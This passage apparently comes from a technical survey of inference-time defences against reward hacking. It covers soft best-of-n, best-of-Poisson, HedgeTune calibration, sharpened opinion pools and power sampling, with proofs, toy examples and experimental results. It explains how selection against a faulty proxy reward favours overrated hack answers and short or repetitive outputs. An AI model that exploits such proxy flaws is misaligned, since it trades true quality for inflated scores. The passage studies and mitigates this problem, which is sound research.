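At β = 0, soft best-of-n picks each of the n answers with equal probability, which is the same as drawing once from the base model. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer, and the method becomes best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent method for the values in between, which adds independent Gumbel noise, divided by β, to each proxy reward and returns the answer with the highest total.

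If β stays fixed while n grows, the output approaches the tilted distribution π_β, because a large pool of draws contains each kind of answer in roughly the base model's proportions. Let V be the variance of exp(β r) under the base model, divided by the square of its mean. Verdun and colleagues prove that

KL(π_β ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + V/n).

With n draws, the error is at most V/n. In the four-answer example, V is 3.0 at β = 1, so 100 draws bring the output within 0.03 nats of the exact tilt. At β = 2, V is 48, and the same guarantee takes about 1,600 draws. For proxy rewards between 0 and 1, the bound becomes sinh²(β/2)/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. Getting within 0.1 nats then takes at most 366 draws at β = 5 and about 55,000 at β = 10. Strong tilts take many draws to approximate because they depend on rare, high-scoring answers that a small pool usually lacks.

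The same work mistakenly claims that no rate faster than 1/n is possible, citing a case with two answers. With two equally likely answers, rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 1, the exact divergence is 0.111 nats at n = 1, 0.030 at n = 2 and 0.007 at n = 4. It falls by a factor of about four each time n doubles, which is consistent with a rate of 1/n². The upper bound is still valid, but soft best-of-n approaches the tilt faster than the bound requires.

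Being close to the tilt matters because the tilt gives the most proxy reward for any given distance from the base model. Verdun and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers whose base probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Soft best-of-n stayed near the best achievable trade-off, while best-of-n fell clearly short of it until n reached about 50. The only reward in this comparison is the proxy, so the result does not show any protection against hacking.

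A bound from Aminian and colleagues is more relevant to hacking. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base model is at most

log( n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−βR)) ).

As n grows, this approaches βR and never exceeds it. With R = 1 and β = 2, the outputs can move at most 2 nats from the base model even if the pool contains a million answers, whereas best-of-n can move them 12.8 nats with the same pool. A fixed β therefore makes a large n much less dangerous, although 2 nats may already be too far for a bad proxy.

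Drawing fewer answers can limit reward hacking better than lowering β. In the four-answer example, best-of-100 has a true reward of 0.33. Keeping n at 100 and choosing the best β, about 0.9, raises this to 0.60, but best-of-10 reaches 0.78 with a tenth of the samples. D's inflated score gives it a large share of the probability whenever it is in the pool, and drawing fewer answers usually keeps it out.

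### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and β. Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. It picks a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one answer, and runs best-of-n with that many answers. The average number of answers is μ + 1, and since μ can be any positive number, an operator can choose an average of 1.5 or 10.3.

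The distribution over proxy quantiles follows in two steps. The guaranteed draw has a quantile of at most u with probability u. All the additional draws fall at or below u with probability exp(μ(u − 1)), which is the average of u^k when k is Poisson with mean μ. The selected answer therefore has a quantile of at most u with probability u exp(μ(u − 1)), and differentiating gives the density

(μu + 1) exp(μ(u − 1)).

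Khalaf and colleagues compared best-of-Poisson with the optimal tilted distribution that has the same expected proxy reward, assuming that proxy rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. In their numerical evaluation, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model exceeded that of the tilted distribution by at most 0.007 nats.

That gap is small, but best-of-n is also close to optimal under the same assumption. Its largest excess over the tilt, at n = 3, is about 0.023 nats. The main practical advantage of best-of-Poisson is that its strength varies continuously, but the amount of computation it needs for each request is unpredictable.

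The method assumes uniform rewards, but real proxy rewards are not uniform. Replacing each score with its quantile makes them uniform, but best-of-Poisson then approximates a tilt of the quantiles, not of the original scores. In the four-answer example at μ = 9, with ten draws on average, best-of-Poisson has a true reward of 0.77, almost the same as best-of-10, whereas tilting by the original scores never gets above 0.59. Like best-of-n, best-of-Poisson ignores how large D's score is.

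### HedgeTune

HedgeTune finds the strength at which expected true reward peaks. It needs a calibration set of answers scored by both proxy and true reward, but no access to the base model's probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues describe versions for best-of-n, soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson.

The algorithm begins by ranking the calibration answers by proxy reward and replacing each score with its quantile u. Write r*(u) for the true reward at quantile u. If a method with strength θ has density p_θ(u), its expected true reward is the integral of r*(u) p_θ(u) from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to θ is

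∫ r*(u) ψ(u,θ) p_θ(u) du,

where ψ is the derivative of log p_θ(u) with respect to θ. A positive ψ means that answers at quantile u gain probability when the strength increases slightly, and a negative ψ means that they lose it. For best-of-n, ψ is 1/n + log u. For best-of-Poisson it is u − 1 + u/(μu + 1).

HedgeTune replaces the integral with a sum over the calibration answers, then uses a root-finding method such as bisection to find the strength at which the sum is zero. For best-of-n, it treats n as a continuous number and rounds the result.

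A toy problem from the same paper can be solved by hand. The true reward at quantile u is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to have a maximum of 1. It rises until u is 12/13, or about 0.92, then falls to zero at the top of the ranking. Setting the derivative of the expected true reward under best-of-n to zero gives n² = 12 × 13, so the best n is about 12.5. The expected true reward is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 at both n = 12 and n = 13, and 0.27 at n = 100. HedgeTune found the correct threshold for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson on this problem.

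Soft best-of-n has no simple density, but its selection probabilities are easy to differentiate. If answer i has quantile u_i and selection probability w_i, and the weighted average quantile in the pool is ū, then

dw_i/dβ = w_i (u_i − ū).

Multiplying by the true reward and summing over the pool gives the covariance between true reward and proxy quantile within that pool. HedgeTune searches for the β at which this covariance, averaged over many pools, is zero.

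For a very large pool, the condition simplifies to zero covariance under the reweighted distribution as a whole. Khalaf and colleagues give this condition in their main text and derive the within-pool version in an appendix. The two can differ when n is small, because some pools contain better answers than others. That variation, which β does not control, adds to the overall covariance.

Zero covariance is the threshold because raising β slightly moves probability from answers ranked below the current average to answers ranked above it. Positive covariance means that higher-ranked answers tend to be better, so this shift raises true reward until the covariance reaches zero and lowers it once the covariance turns negative.

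A sign change in the covariance marks the highest true reward only if the change is from positive to negative. A change in the other direction marks the lowest true reward, and if the covariance never changes sign, the best setting is at one end of the range. The single-turning-point theorem from the previous section does not apply to soft best-of-n, so the covariance may also change sign several times. Khalaf and colleagues found that their ordinary density estimates made the search numerically unstable for this method. A more robust option is to estimate the true reward at many values of β and choose the β with the highest estimate. This takes little computation because every estimate can reuse the same scored answers.

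### What the experiments found

Khalaf and colleagues ran two experiments with small models. For the artificial test mentioned earlier, they had a Pythia-1.4B model write 60,000 summaries, all of the same Reddit post so that the scores would be comparable. They used a reward model trained on summarisation as the true reward, and made the proxy by reversing its scores for the top summaries.

The reversed group made up 5% to 20% of the summaries. With 5% reversed and n at about 50 or more, soft best-of-n with the best β gained about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. "True reward" here means the chance that the selected summary scored at least 10% better than a randomly chosen one.

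The 10% advantage is over best-of-n with the same number of draws rather than with its best n. An operator could also have avoided the later losses by stopping best-of-n at that best n. The result shows that tuning β can make a large n safe, but not that doing so outperforms using a smaller n.

The other experiment used the small trained proxies described in the previous section, with AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true reward. The 32 proxies covered four training-set sizes, each with and without reversed labels, with four random seeds per combination.

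Where hacking occurred, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β reached the same peak true reward as best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. As n grew further, its true reward stayed almost level while theirs fell. Hacking was more pronounced with reversed labels and with less training data.

Some proxies trained with reversed labels showed the opposite of hacking, with true reward falling or staying flat at small and medium n, then rising suddenly at large n. Khalaf and colleagues do not explain this pattern. It complicates tuning because an operator who tried only small values of n would wrongly conclude that reweighting was useless, and a root-finder might settle on the low point in true reward.

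Aminian and colleagues ran a smaller test in which the 1-billion-parameter Olmo-2 model answered prompts from AttaQ, a dataset designed to expose safety failures. They compared a strong reward model, ArmoRM 8B, with a weaker one, Beaver 7B, and used a language model to judge true quality. With the weaker reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. This agrees with the results from Khalaf and colleagues, although both studies used another model in place of human judgement.

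### Why a moderate β can be better

Aminian and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for stopping at a moderate β. They study regret, which is the true reward of the best possible answer minus the expected true reward of the method. As n goes to infinity, their upper bound on the regret of soft best-of-n is

√ε_β × (1/√a + 1/√b) + log(1/b)/β.

Here a is the base model's total probability of producing an answer with the highest proxy reward, and b is its probability of producing one with the highest true reward. The quantity ε_β measures the proxy's error:

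ε_β = (1/β) log E[ exp(β (true reward − proxy reward)²) ],

where the average is over the base model's answers. When β is close to zero, ε_β is the ordinary mean squared error, so a rare mistake hardly matters. As β increases, large errors count for more, and in the limit ε_β is the largest squared error on any answer the base model can produce. The corresponding bound for best-of-n contains this worst-case error.

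Raising β increases the error part of the bound, because the method gives more weight to answers that the proxy may have badly overrated, but it reduces the other part, log(1/b)/β, which is the loss from staying too close to the base model. If the proxy has no errors, only the second effect remains, so best-of-n has the lowest bound. If the proxy has rare large errors, a moderate β can give the lowest bound.

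The four-answer example shows how far these bounds are from practical use. Dividing its proxy rewards by 4 puts them between 0 and 1, as the theory requires. The regret bound for best-of-n is then about 12, although no method could have a regret above 0.9. For soft best-of-n, the bound is smallest near β = 2.5, where it is still 5.4. The true reward of the tilt peaks near β = 3.2 on this scale, so the bound's minimum is in roughly the right place. The example is invented, so this may not happen with a real reward model. Even if it did, calculating the bound requires the true rewards.

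### Where do the true rewards come from?

The main objection to HedgeTune is that it needs true rewards, and a proxy is necessary only because those are missing. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the true rewards are needed only once, for calibration. An operator could get them from a language model acting as a judge, or from a stronger reward model that would be too expensive to run on every request. If only preference data is available, they suggest an ordinary search over settings. Wang and colleagues also calibrate on a small set of answers with known true rewards, but they fit several weights at once.

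This answers the objection about cost, since a budget may cover a thousand expensive judgements but not a thousand per minute. The judge must still be trustworthy. If the judge and the proxy both overrate long answers, calibration will find the strength that is best according to the judge, which may make answers much longer than people prefer.

The calibration set also has to contain the hacks. In the four-answer example, D makes up 1% of the base model's answers, so a random set of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no D, and a set of 300 has a 5% chance. If D is missing, true reward will appear to rise with every increase in n, and tuning would select the largest n allowed. Because proxy scores are easier to obtain than judgements of true reward, it is better to generate many more answers and use most of the judgements on those with the highest proxy scores, with weights to correct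 for the uneven sampling.

A threshold depends on the base model, the reward model and the prompts, so changing any of them can move it. Khalaf and colleagues did not test whether a setting tuned on one kind of prompt works on another.

Suppose an operator has chosen n = 10 in the four-answer example, and the prompts then change so that D rises from 1% to 10% of the base model's answers and C falls from 19% to 10%, while A and B keep their shares. Best-of-10 now has a true reward of 0.28, below the 0.42 of a single draw, and the best setting is n = 3. This would be hard to detect from the proxy rewards alone, because they rise when D becomes more common.

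Using one strength for every prompt causes a similar loss even if the prompts never change. Suppose half of the prompts are like the changed ones, and on the other half the base model produces C 20% of the time and never produces D. The first group does best at n = 3, with a true reward of 0.465, while the second keeps improving with more draws, approaching 0.9. The best shared setting is n = 5, which averages 0.61 over both groups, compared with 0.68 for separate settings.

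Sharing one β across prompts causes a further problem in soft best-of-n, because β multiplies differences in score. If one prompt's scores are twice as spread out as another's, the same β tilts its answers twice as strongly. HedgeTune avoids this by working with quantiles, but to use the β it finds, an operator has to convert the scores of each new prompt's answers to quantiles too. With only a few draws, those quantiles are rough estimates. Best-of-n and best-of-Poisson need no conversion, since they use only the order of the scores.

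## Does sharpening the base model's own preferences protect against a faulty reward?

Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson adjust how much the proxy reward counts and leave the base model's probabilities as they are. Wang and colleagues add a second setting that controls how much those probabilities count. If the base model would rarely write a particular reward hack, giving its probabilities more weight should make that hack less likely.

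### The sharpened and tilted distribution

The new distribution comes from a small change to the tilting objective. Besides the proxy reward, each answer now earns a bonus proportional to the log of its probability under the base model:

E_q( β r(x,y) + (α − 1) log p(y|x) ) − KL(q‖p).

The earlier proof for tilting works for any reward, so it works for this sum too. The best q is proportional to p exp(βr + (α − 1) log p). Since exp((α − 1) log p) is p^(α−1), this equals

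π_α,β(y|x) = p(y|x)^α exp(β r(x,y)) / C,

where C again makes the probabilities add up to 1. KL-regularised best-of-n, which the next section covers, adds the same kind of log-probability term to its scores.

At α = 1 the bonus vanishes, leaving the ordinary tilt. HedgeTune, applied to soft best-of-n, searches for the best β ≥ 0 in this case. Values of α above 1 sharpen the base model, and as α grows with β fixed, all the probability moves to the most likely answer, whatever its reward. Values between 0 and 1 flatten the base model. At α = 0 the base model drops out, and each possible text has probability proportional to exp(βr). This makes sense for a multiple-choice question but would work very badly for free text, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. A negative α favours answers that are unlikely under the base model.

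Wang and colleagues also allow β to be negative, which favours answers with low proxy rewards. This is useful if the reward model is wrong more often than chance.

In the four-answer example, tilting at β = 2 gave the hack, D, most of the probability. The table shows what sharpening changes.

| α | β | Chance of A or B | Chance of C | Chance of D | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
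| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

Sharpening alone lowers the true reward because the most likely answer, A, is poor. Tilting alone at β = 2 also lowers it. Together they raise it to 0.71, well above 0.59, the most that tilting alone can reach at any strength.

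This happens because p^α exp(βr) equals (p exp((β/α) r))^α. The ratio β/α determines which answer is most likely, and for a given ratio, a larger α concentrates more probability on that answer. When α and β are both 2, the distribution is the β = 1 tilt with every probability squared and renormalised. C was already the most likely answer under that tilt, at 43%, so squaring raises its probability. Increasing α and β without limit while keeping them equal would put all the probability on C, for a true reward of 0.9.

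C stays ahead of D as long as

β/α < log(p_C / p_D) / (r_D − r_C),

which is 2.94/2, or 1.47, in the example. The protection therefore depends on the good answer being likelier than the hack. It also has a lower limit: if β/α falls below 0.48, the dull answer A overtakes C.

Now suppose the base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D are 0.30, 0.19, 0.01 and 0.50, so the hack, D, is the most likely answer. D might be a popular misconception, which a language model repeats because people often write it and a reward model scores highly because people often believe it. Sharpening at α = 2 without using the reward raises D's share from 0.50 to 0.66 and cuts the true reward from 0.21 to 0.13. Using a negative β instead, with α = 1 and β = −1, lowers D's share to 0.02 and raises the true reward to 0.35. But an operator would only know to do this after measuring some true rewards.

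### Pooling several models

A reward model can be treated as a language model whose probability for each answer is proportional to exp(r). If q is that distribution, the formula becomes p^α q^β. Statisticians call such a product a logarithmic opinion pool and use it to combine several experts' forecasts. They usually require the weights, here α and β, to be non-negative and to add up to one. Wang and colleagues drop both requirements and call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP.

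The pool extends to any number of models. If s_i(x,y) is the score from model i, meaning a log-probability for a language model or a reward for a reward model, the pooled distribution is proportional to

exp( ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + … + ω_m s_m ).

To sample from it approximately, Wang and colleagues draw n answers from the base model, which is model 1, and pick one with probability proportional to

exp( ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + … + ω_m s_m − s₁ ).

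The method subtracts s₁ because sampling the answers from the base model already counts that model's probabilities once. With one language model and one reward model, the exponent is (α − 1) log p + βr. The procedure is soft best-of-n with a different reward, so the guarantee that its error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n still applies. A "hard" version returns the answer with the largest exponent.

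The weights come from a calibration set:

1. For each calibration prompt, draw n answers from the base model. Score every answer with each model in the pool and with the true reward.
2. Set all the weights to 1 and compute each answer's probability of selection.
3. Compute the expected true reward, averaged over the prompts, and subtract λ times the sum of the squared weights.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that increases this total, then recompute the probabilities and repeat. Wang and colleagues take 500 steps.

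Without the penalty, the derivative of the objective with respect to ω_i is the covariance between the true reward and the score s_i across answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. HedgeTune sets this same quantity to zero to find β, but here it is calculated for every weight. A model's weight rises as long as its score still helps distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Without the penalty λ, the best weights may be infinite, as in the four-answer example, where raising α and β together always helped. Wang and colleagues used a small penalty for their mathematics experiment and none for multiple-choice questions.

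### Why more models may not help

Wang and colleagues analyse the pool for questions with two possible answers. For each model, let L_i be the log of the odds it gives to the correct answer, which is positive when the model is right. They assume that across questions these log-odds follow a joint normal distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The pool's log-odds are then normal too. If the pool always returns the answer it favours, its accuracy is

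Φ( ω·μ / √(ωᵀΣω) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ.

If the m models are equally good, each L_i has mean 1 and variance σ², and every pair has correlation η, the best accuracy is

Φ( √( m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))) ) ).

With independent errors (η = 0) this approaches 100% as m grows. With any positive correlation, it levels off at Φ(1/(σ√η)). For models that are right 69% of the time on their own (σ = 2), the formula gives these accuracies:

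| Correlation between models | 1 model | 4 models | 16 models | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 81% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 74% | 75% | 76% |

Language models learn from overlapping text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The same problem affects reward-model ensembles, a defence discussed in a later section.

The cap applies to models of equal quality. When one model is clearly worse than the other, correlation can help. Suppose two models have log-odds with means of 1 and 0.2, standard deviations of 1, and a correlation of 0.8. Alone, they are right 84% and 58% of the time. The best weights are in the ratio 0.84 to −0.60, and the pool is right 92% of the time. The weak model gets a negative weight even though it is better than chance, because its score carries little information about the answer but a lot about the strong model's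 errors, and subtracting it cancels some of those errors.

The analysis also explains why hard selection beats sampling on questions with one right answer. Sampling from the pool sometimes returns the less favoured answer, and only very large weights prevent this.

### A faulty reward on multiple-choice questions

The most direct test of whether sharpening protects against a faulty reward used ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, many of them illustrated, with two to five options each. The base model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model that reads images and text. Its answers were single letters, so Wang and colleagues could sample exactly from the sharpened and tilted distribution. Their proxy was an artificial reward that favored a wrong option at a chosen error rate. They fitted α and β on 200 questions and tested them on the other 4,041.

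Without any reward, sampling from the model gave 63.4% accuracy, and always choosing its most likely letter gave 66.1%. Following the proxy alone gave exactly the proxy's accuracy. The fitted combination of model and proxy was generally more accurate than either alone. As the proxy got worse, the combination's accuracy fell back to the base model's. Two newer vision-language models with 4 billion parameters gave similar results.

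A short calculation shows what β ought to be in such a test. Suppose that a question has K options, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 to one of them and 0 to the rest. It endorses the correct option with probability a, and its errors fall evenly on the wrong options. By Bayes' rule, an endorsement should multiply the base model's odds on that option, relative to any other, by a(K − 1)/(1 − a). That corresponds to

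β = log( a(K − 1) / (1 − a) ).

With four options, β should be 3.3 for a proxy that is right 90% of the time, 0 for one that guesses at random, and −1.1 for one that is right 10% of the time. The fitted weights followed this pattern. Random guessing scores roughly 40% on ScienceQA, and the best β was negative for proxies below that accuracy, because their endorsement of an option was evidence against it. As the proxy got worse beyond that point, the reweighted model's accuracy rose again. When α was fixed at 1 and β could not be negative, the fitted β was 0 for every proxy with an accuracy of 40% or lower.

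Most of the protection in this experiment comes from β. Fitting it correctly is enough to stop a bad proxy from lowering accuracy below the base model's. Once the proxy is useless, α adds 2.7 points, which is the difference between sampling a letter and taking the most likely one. At intermediate proxy accuracies the fitted α was larger, so the base model's confidence counted for more where the proxy was doubtful.

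The artificial proxy is also easier to calibrate against than a rare hack like D. It errs at a steady rate, so 200 calibration questions are enough to estimate how far to trust it.

### Four small models on school mathematics

The second experiment used free-text answers to GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren. Wang and colleagues combined four small language models: Gemma-3-1B, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each served in turn as the base model and generated up to 200 answers per problem, which all four then scored. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over pools of 20 to 200 answers.

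| Base model | One draw | Pool, sampled | Pool, hard selection | Best best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

The last column shows the strongest of several best-of-n baselines, which ranked answers by one model's likelihood or by the plain sum of all four. Any kind of selection gives most of the improvement over a single draw. With Gemma-3 as the base model, the calibrated pool scores 0.7 points higher than best-of-n when sampled and 3.4 points higher with hard selection. With Phi-3.5, it gives no improvement. This comparison slightly favors the baselines, because an operator would not know in advance which one would be best.

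The fitted weights show that sharpening the base model contributed little in the two weakest cases. When Gemma-3 generated the answers, its own weight was −0.04 and Phi-3.5's was 33.9. When Qwen2 generated them, its own weight was −2.4 and Phi-3.5's was 35.0. In effect, a strong model was used to select the better answers from a weak one. Anyone able to score 200 candidates with Phi-3.5 could instead have used it to generate one answer and solved 81.5% of the problems, more than any pool with a different base model. Qwen3 is a better case for pooling, since its fitted weight was 17.0, almost the same as Phi-3.5's.

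This experiment also departs from the theory. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers get lower scores. Wang and colleagues divided each log-probability by the number of tokens to avoid favouring short answers. This is sensible, but it means the pool is no longer a product of powers of whole-answer probabilities. The candidates still come from the base model's whole-answer distribution, while the selection rule subtracts only a per-token average. The experiment therefore tests a calibrated scoring rule inspired by the formula and leaves the formula itself untested on free text.

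Instead of fitting the weights, Wang and colleagues tried setting them to Σ⁻¹μ, with μ and Σ estimated from pairs of correct and incorrect answers. This solved 62.9% of problems with Qwen2 and 76.2% with Qwen3, close to the fitted pools' results. With Gemma-3 it solved 43.4%, no better than a single draw, apparently because the covariance matrix was almost impossible to invert accurately.

This experiment is only a limited test of reward hacking. Likelihood under another language model is an imperfect proxy for correctness, and trusting it too much can do harm. But none of the four scorers had been trained to predict human preferences, so the experiment doesn't include the faults that this training produces, such as a bias toward longer answers. A more informative test would vary α with a reward model already known to make best-of-n performance decline, such as RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. Wang and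 colleagues describe their experiments as narrow and ran them all on one desktop graphics card.

### Sharpening without a reward

One way to avoid a faulty proxy is to sample without one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled from p^α alone, a method known as power sampling, though not because they were concerned about a faulty proxy. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model's probability on answers that were already likely, and Karan and Du wanted to see whether sharpening could produce the same gains without training.

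Most language-model software has a temperature setting, which raises each next-token probability to a power and renormalises. Setting the temperature to 1/α is not the same as sampling whole answers from p^α. Suppose a model writes two-token answers, with probability 0.44 for "ab" and 0.28 each for "ba" and "bb". (These are Karan and Du's numbers rescaled, since theirs add up to 0.9.) The first token is b 56% of the time. Temperature 1/2 squares the first-token probabilities and renormalises, which raises that to 62%. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers instead gives 0.194 for "ab" and 0.078 for each of the others, so after renormalising, the first token is a 55% of the time. Power sampling favours tokens that lead to one very likely continuation, whereas temperature favours tokens with many mediocre ones. Karan and Du argue that power sampling is better for reasoning, because a plausible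 early step can commit an answer to a bad path.

Sampling from p^α exactly is as hard as sampling from the tilt. Karan and Du use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes repeated random changes to a text and accepts or rejects them by a rule that would yield the right distribution if it ran for long enough. Their version works in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Extend the text by one block, using the base model at temperature 1/α.
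2. Choose a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Keep the rewrite with probability min(1, A), where A is the ratio of the new text's p^α to the old text's, corrected for how easily each could have been proposed from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

This method generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where T is the answer's length in tokens, B is the block length in tokens and N is the number of rewrites per block. For the average answer of 679 tokens, the multiple was 8.84.

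The experiments used three small open models at α = 4. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column is for models trained with reinforcement learning on similar problems.

| | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
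| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Karan and Du stress the gains over ordinary sampling, such as 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Lowering the temperature, which requires no extra compute, provides 19.4 of those points. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, power sampling beat reinforcement learning for all three models. The largest gap was for Phi-3.5, which scored 73.2% with power sampling and 13.4% after reinforcement learning. That gap overstates power sampling's advantage, because reinforcement learning had lowered Phi-3.5's score from 21.3%.

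Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the method with the same α and number of rewrites on three other small models. On MATH-500 it improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points over sampling at temperature 0.6, a stricter baseline than the unsharpened model. Reinforcement learning scored about 10 points higher still. On the harder AIME competition problems, power sampling brought no consistent gain:

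| | Likeliest token each time | Sampling | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, and the first column comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little. The failures are more informative. Compared with ordinary sampling, the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is very easy to predict, so a method that favors predictable text may well produce it.

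It is also doubtful whether power sampling samples from p^α in practice. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that as α rose, Karan and Du's sampler accepted almost only rewrites that increased the likelihood, so it behaved like a simple search for more likely text. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial answers in parallel and reports matching or beating the original sampler in 13 of 16 tests while running 7 to 40 times faster. Talwar and colleagues found a similar problem with this method. In one run at α = 4 with 64 partial answers, the weight was concentrated on the equivalent of about 8 of them within 64 tokens.

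Talwar and colleagues then tried a much simpler method. They ran several low-temperature samples in parallel and periodically replaced the less likely ones with copies of the most likely. This reproduced most of the gains, so power sampling in practice is close to best-of-n with the base model's likelihood as the proxy reward.

### Likelihood as a proxy that can be hacked

On this view, sharpening replaces the reward model with another proxy, the base model's own likelihood. Likelihood correlates with correctness on many problems, but imperfectly, and a strong enough search will find outputs that are likely but wrong.

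One fault of sharpening is that it can favor a wrong answer when the correct one is split among several solutions. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer by three different routes, each with probability 0.2, for a total of 60%, and a wrong answer by a single route with probability 0.4. Sharpening with α = 2 raises the wrong answer's share to 57%, and α = 4 raises it to 84%. A majority vote that would usually be right with ordinary samples would then usually be wrong. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) studies this kind of conflict between sharpening and rules that combine several samples.

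A more general problem is that sharpening favours shorter answers. If each token has an average log-probability of −0.3, a hundred extra tokens lower an answer's log-probability by 30. At α = 2, sharpening then favours the shorter answer by an additional factor of e^30, or about ten trillion, whereas a two-point difference in proxy reward at β = 1 contributes a factor of about 7. An α slightly above 1 could be useful, because reward models often overrate long answers and mild sharpening would counteract that. But an α of 2 on whole-answer probabilities could completely outweigh the reward.

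Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, showed the effect of strong search. They used reinforcement learning to train small models to produce the outputs most likely under the original model, and compared them with models trained the same way to give correct answers. They also tested power sampling. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| | Llama-3.2-3B, Math-500 | Qwen2.5-3B, Math-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 |
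|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.2 | 58.3 | 29.5 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 46.3 | 65.8 | 27.6 |
| Same sampler, α = 1 | 30.5 | 47.7 | 22.4 |
| Trained on likelihood, best checkpoint | 40.9 | 63.5 | 35.4 |
| Trained on likelihood, end of training | 1.9 | 19.6 | 12.0 |
| Trained on correctness, end of training | 51.5 | 66.9 | 40.9 |

Training on likelihood made accuracy rise and then fall, as training on a faulty reward model does. In the Qwen3-4B run that Mittal and colleagues plot in detail, likelihood kept increasing while accuracy improved and then collapsed, and the responses kept getting shorter. When they changed the training so that ending an answer early no longer improved its score, the two 3-billion-parameter models finished at 44.5% and 60.0% on Math-500, instead of 1.9% and 19.6%. The bias toward short answers therefore accounts for most of the collapse.

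They conclude that sharpening at inference time works partly because it is too weak to reach its objective. This fits evidence from Talwar and colleagues that the samplers stop far short of p^α. However, when Talwar and colleagues trained a model to approximate p^α at α = 4, they saw inconsistent gains rather than a general collapse.

Their evidence that power sampling hurts on hard problems is weaker. At α = 1 the sampler should reproduce the base model, yet its accuracy was 7 to 11 points lower in the three columns above, so something in the implementation or its settings reduced accuracy before any sharpening. Compared with α = 1, sharpening raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 5 points. The independent AIME results from Zhang and colleagues are a better reason to doubt the method there. On Minerva, another set of mathematics problems, power sampling with Qwen2.5-3B solved 30.7%, compared with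 27.2% after training on correctness.

Mittal and colleagues also trained models towards p^α exp(βr), with a reward for correct answers, so their results show how the two settings interact. They write β for the weight of the penalty, so their values of 0.01 and 0.0001 correspond to tilting strengths of 100 and 10,000. These are the Math-500 results for Qwen2.5-3B at the end of training:

| Tilting strength β | α = 1 | α = 1.25 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
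|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 61.3 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 64.0 | 64.6 | 63.7 | 19.4 |
| 10,000 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 66.4 | 65.6 |

With no reward, mild sharpening adds about 3 points. With a strong and accurate reward it adds nothing, and at α = 4 even a strength of 100 is too little to prevent the collapse. On AIME 2024, an α of 1.25 at the highest strength raised the best checkpoint from 45.3% to 47.0%, but by the end of training the sharpened run had fallen behind the unsharpened one, at 44.2%. The reward in these runs checked the final answer, so sharpening had no fault to correct. Sharpening can help more when the reward is faulty, but an operator would have to calibrate α along with β, on answers that vary in length as much as those users will receive.

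## Can over-optimisation be limited without knowing the true reward?

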